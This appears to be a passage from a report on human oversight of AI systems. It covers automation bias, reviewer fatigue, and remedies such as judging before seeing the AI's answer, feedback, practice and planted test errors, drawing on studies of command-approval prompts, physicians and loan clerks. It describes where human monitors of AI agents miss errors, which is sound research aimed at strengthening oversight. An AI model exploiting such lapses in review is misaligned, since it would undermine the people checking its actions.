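Auto mode blocked 937 commands, or 89.0%. If a command had been stopped whenever either the tester or auto mode blocked it, 943 would have been stopped, or 89.6%. A person reading every prompt would therefore have stopped six more commands, but would also have spent time reading all the harmless ones.

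This comparison leaves out how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked. The testers also read many routine prompts, and a person who saw only a few doubtful commands might catch a larger share. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues list ways to help supervisors, many of them from research on older technology. One of the best supported is asking people to judge a case before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites experiments in which this reduced over-reliance on decision aids. But a clerk who assesses every loan before seeing the agent's rating saves no time, so a bank would probably use the method only for a sample or for the riskiest cases. Utah could use it to check whether physicians' 91% agreement with Doctronic's agent reflects independent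 judgement. The method is harder to apply to an agent that takes 40 steps, since the reviewer would have to plan the whole task separately. People may also resist it. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users like systems less when they reduce over-reliance.

According to *Trusting the Tool*, an AI's explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. In the loan example from the previous section, a screen showing the debtor's date of birth next to Nadia's would have let the clerk find the error in seconds, whereas a fluent paragraph about her credit risk would not have.

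Feedback may make explanations more useful, because it helps people learn when the AI tends to be wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' review. Explanations were associated with better teamwork when people also learned whether their decisions had been correct, and with worse teamwork when they did not. The studies also differed in other ways, so the effect of feedback needs a direct test. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study also improved after seeing how their earlier solutions did, fixing 28% of silent errors in the first round and 51% in the second. Practice could explain some or all of that improvement.

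General training about AI is not enough to prevent automation bias. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received wrong suggestions from a language model reasoned less accurately than those who received correct ones. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether the course reduced automation bias.

Regular practice without AI is meant to preserve the skills that reviewers need. Nobody in the colonoscopy studies tested this remedy, but the Polish results suggest that some practice may not be enough. The 19 doctors did an average of 34 colonoscopies each without AI in the three months after its introduction, and their detection rate still fell. Practice also costs money, because employers have to pay people to do by hand what software could do faster.

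Breaks, shorter shifts and rotation between tasks are ways to reduce fatigue. The fall in refusals from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study is a good reason to try them, but the study did not test whether a break brings the rate back up. Reducing the number of prompts may work better. In Yan's experiment, the model that filtered out harmless actions cut prompts from 18 to 10, and people blocked only slightly fewer unrequested actions.

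Anthropic and Dissanayake and colleagues both planted errors to measure how many people miss, as a bank could do with test payments. It is less clear whether planted errors also keep people alert. If vigilance fades after a single trouble-free task, the company would have to plant them very often. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge staff. They also warn that people may learn to do well on the measure without reviewing more carefully.

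The public may also assume that untested oversight works. In an Oxford Internet Institute podcast, the researcher Johann Laux says people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop, and this trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective. He wants organisations to test whether their overseers can use the instructions they receive, though he concedes that this is slower and more expensive than ticking a box. Planting errors in the overseers' ordinary work would make the test cheaper.
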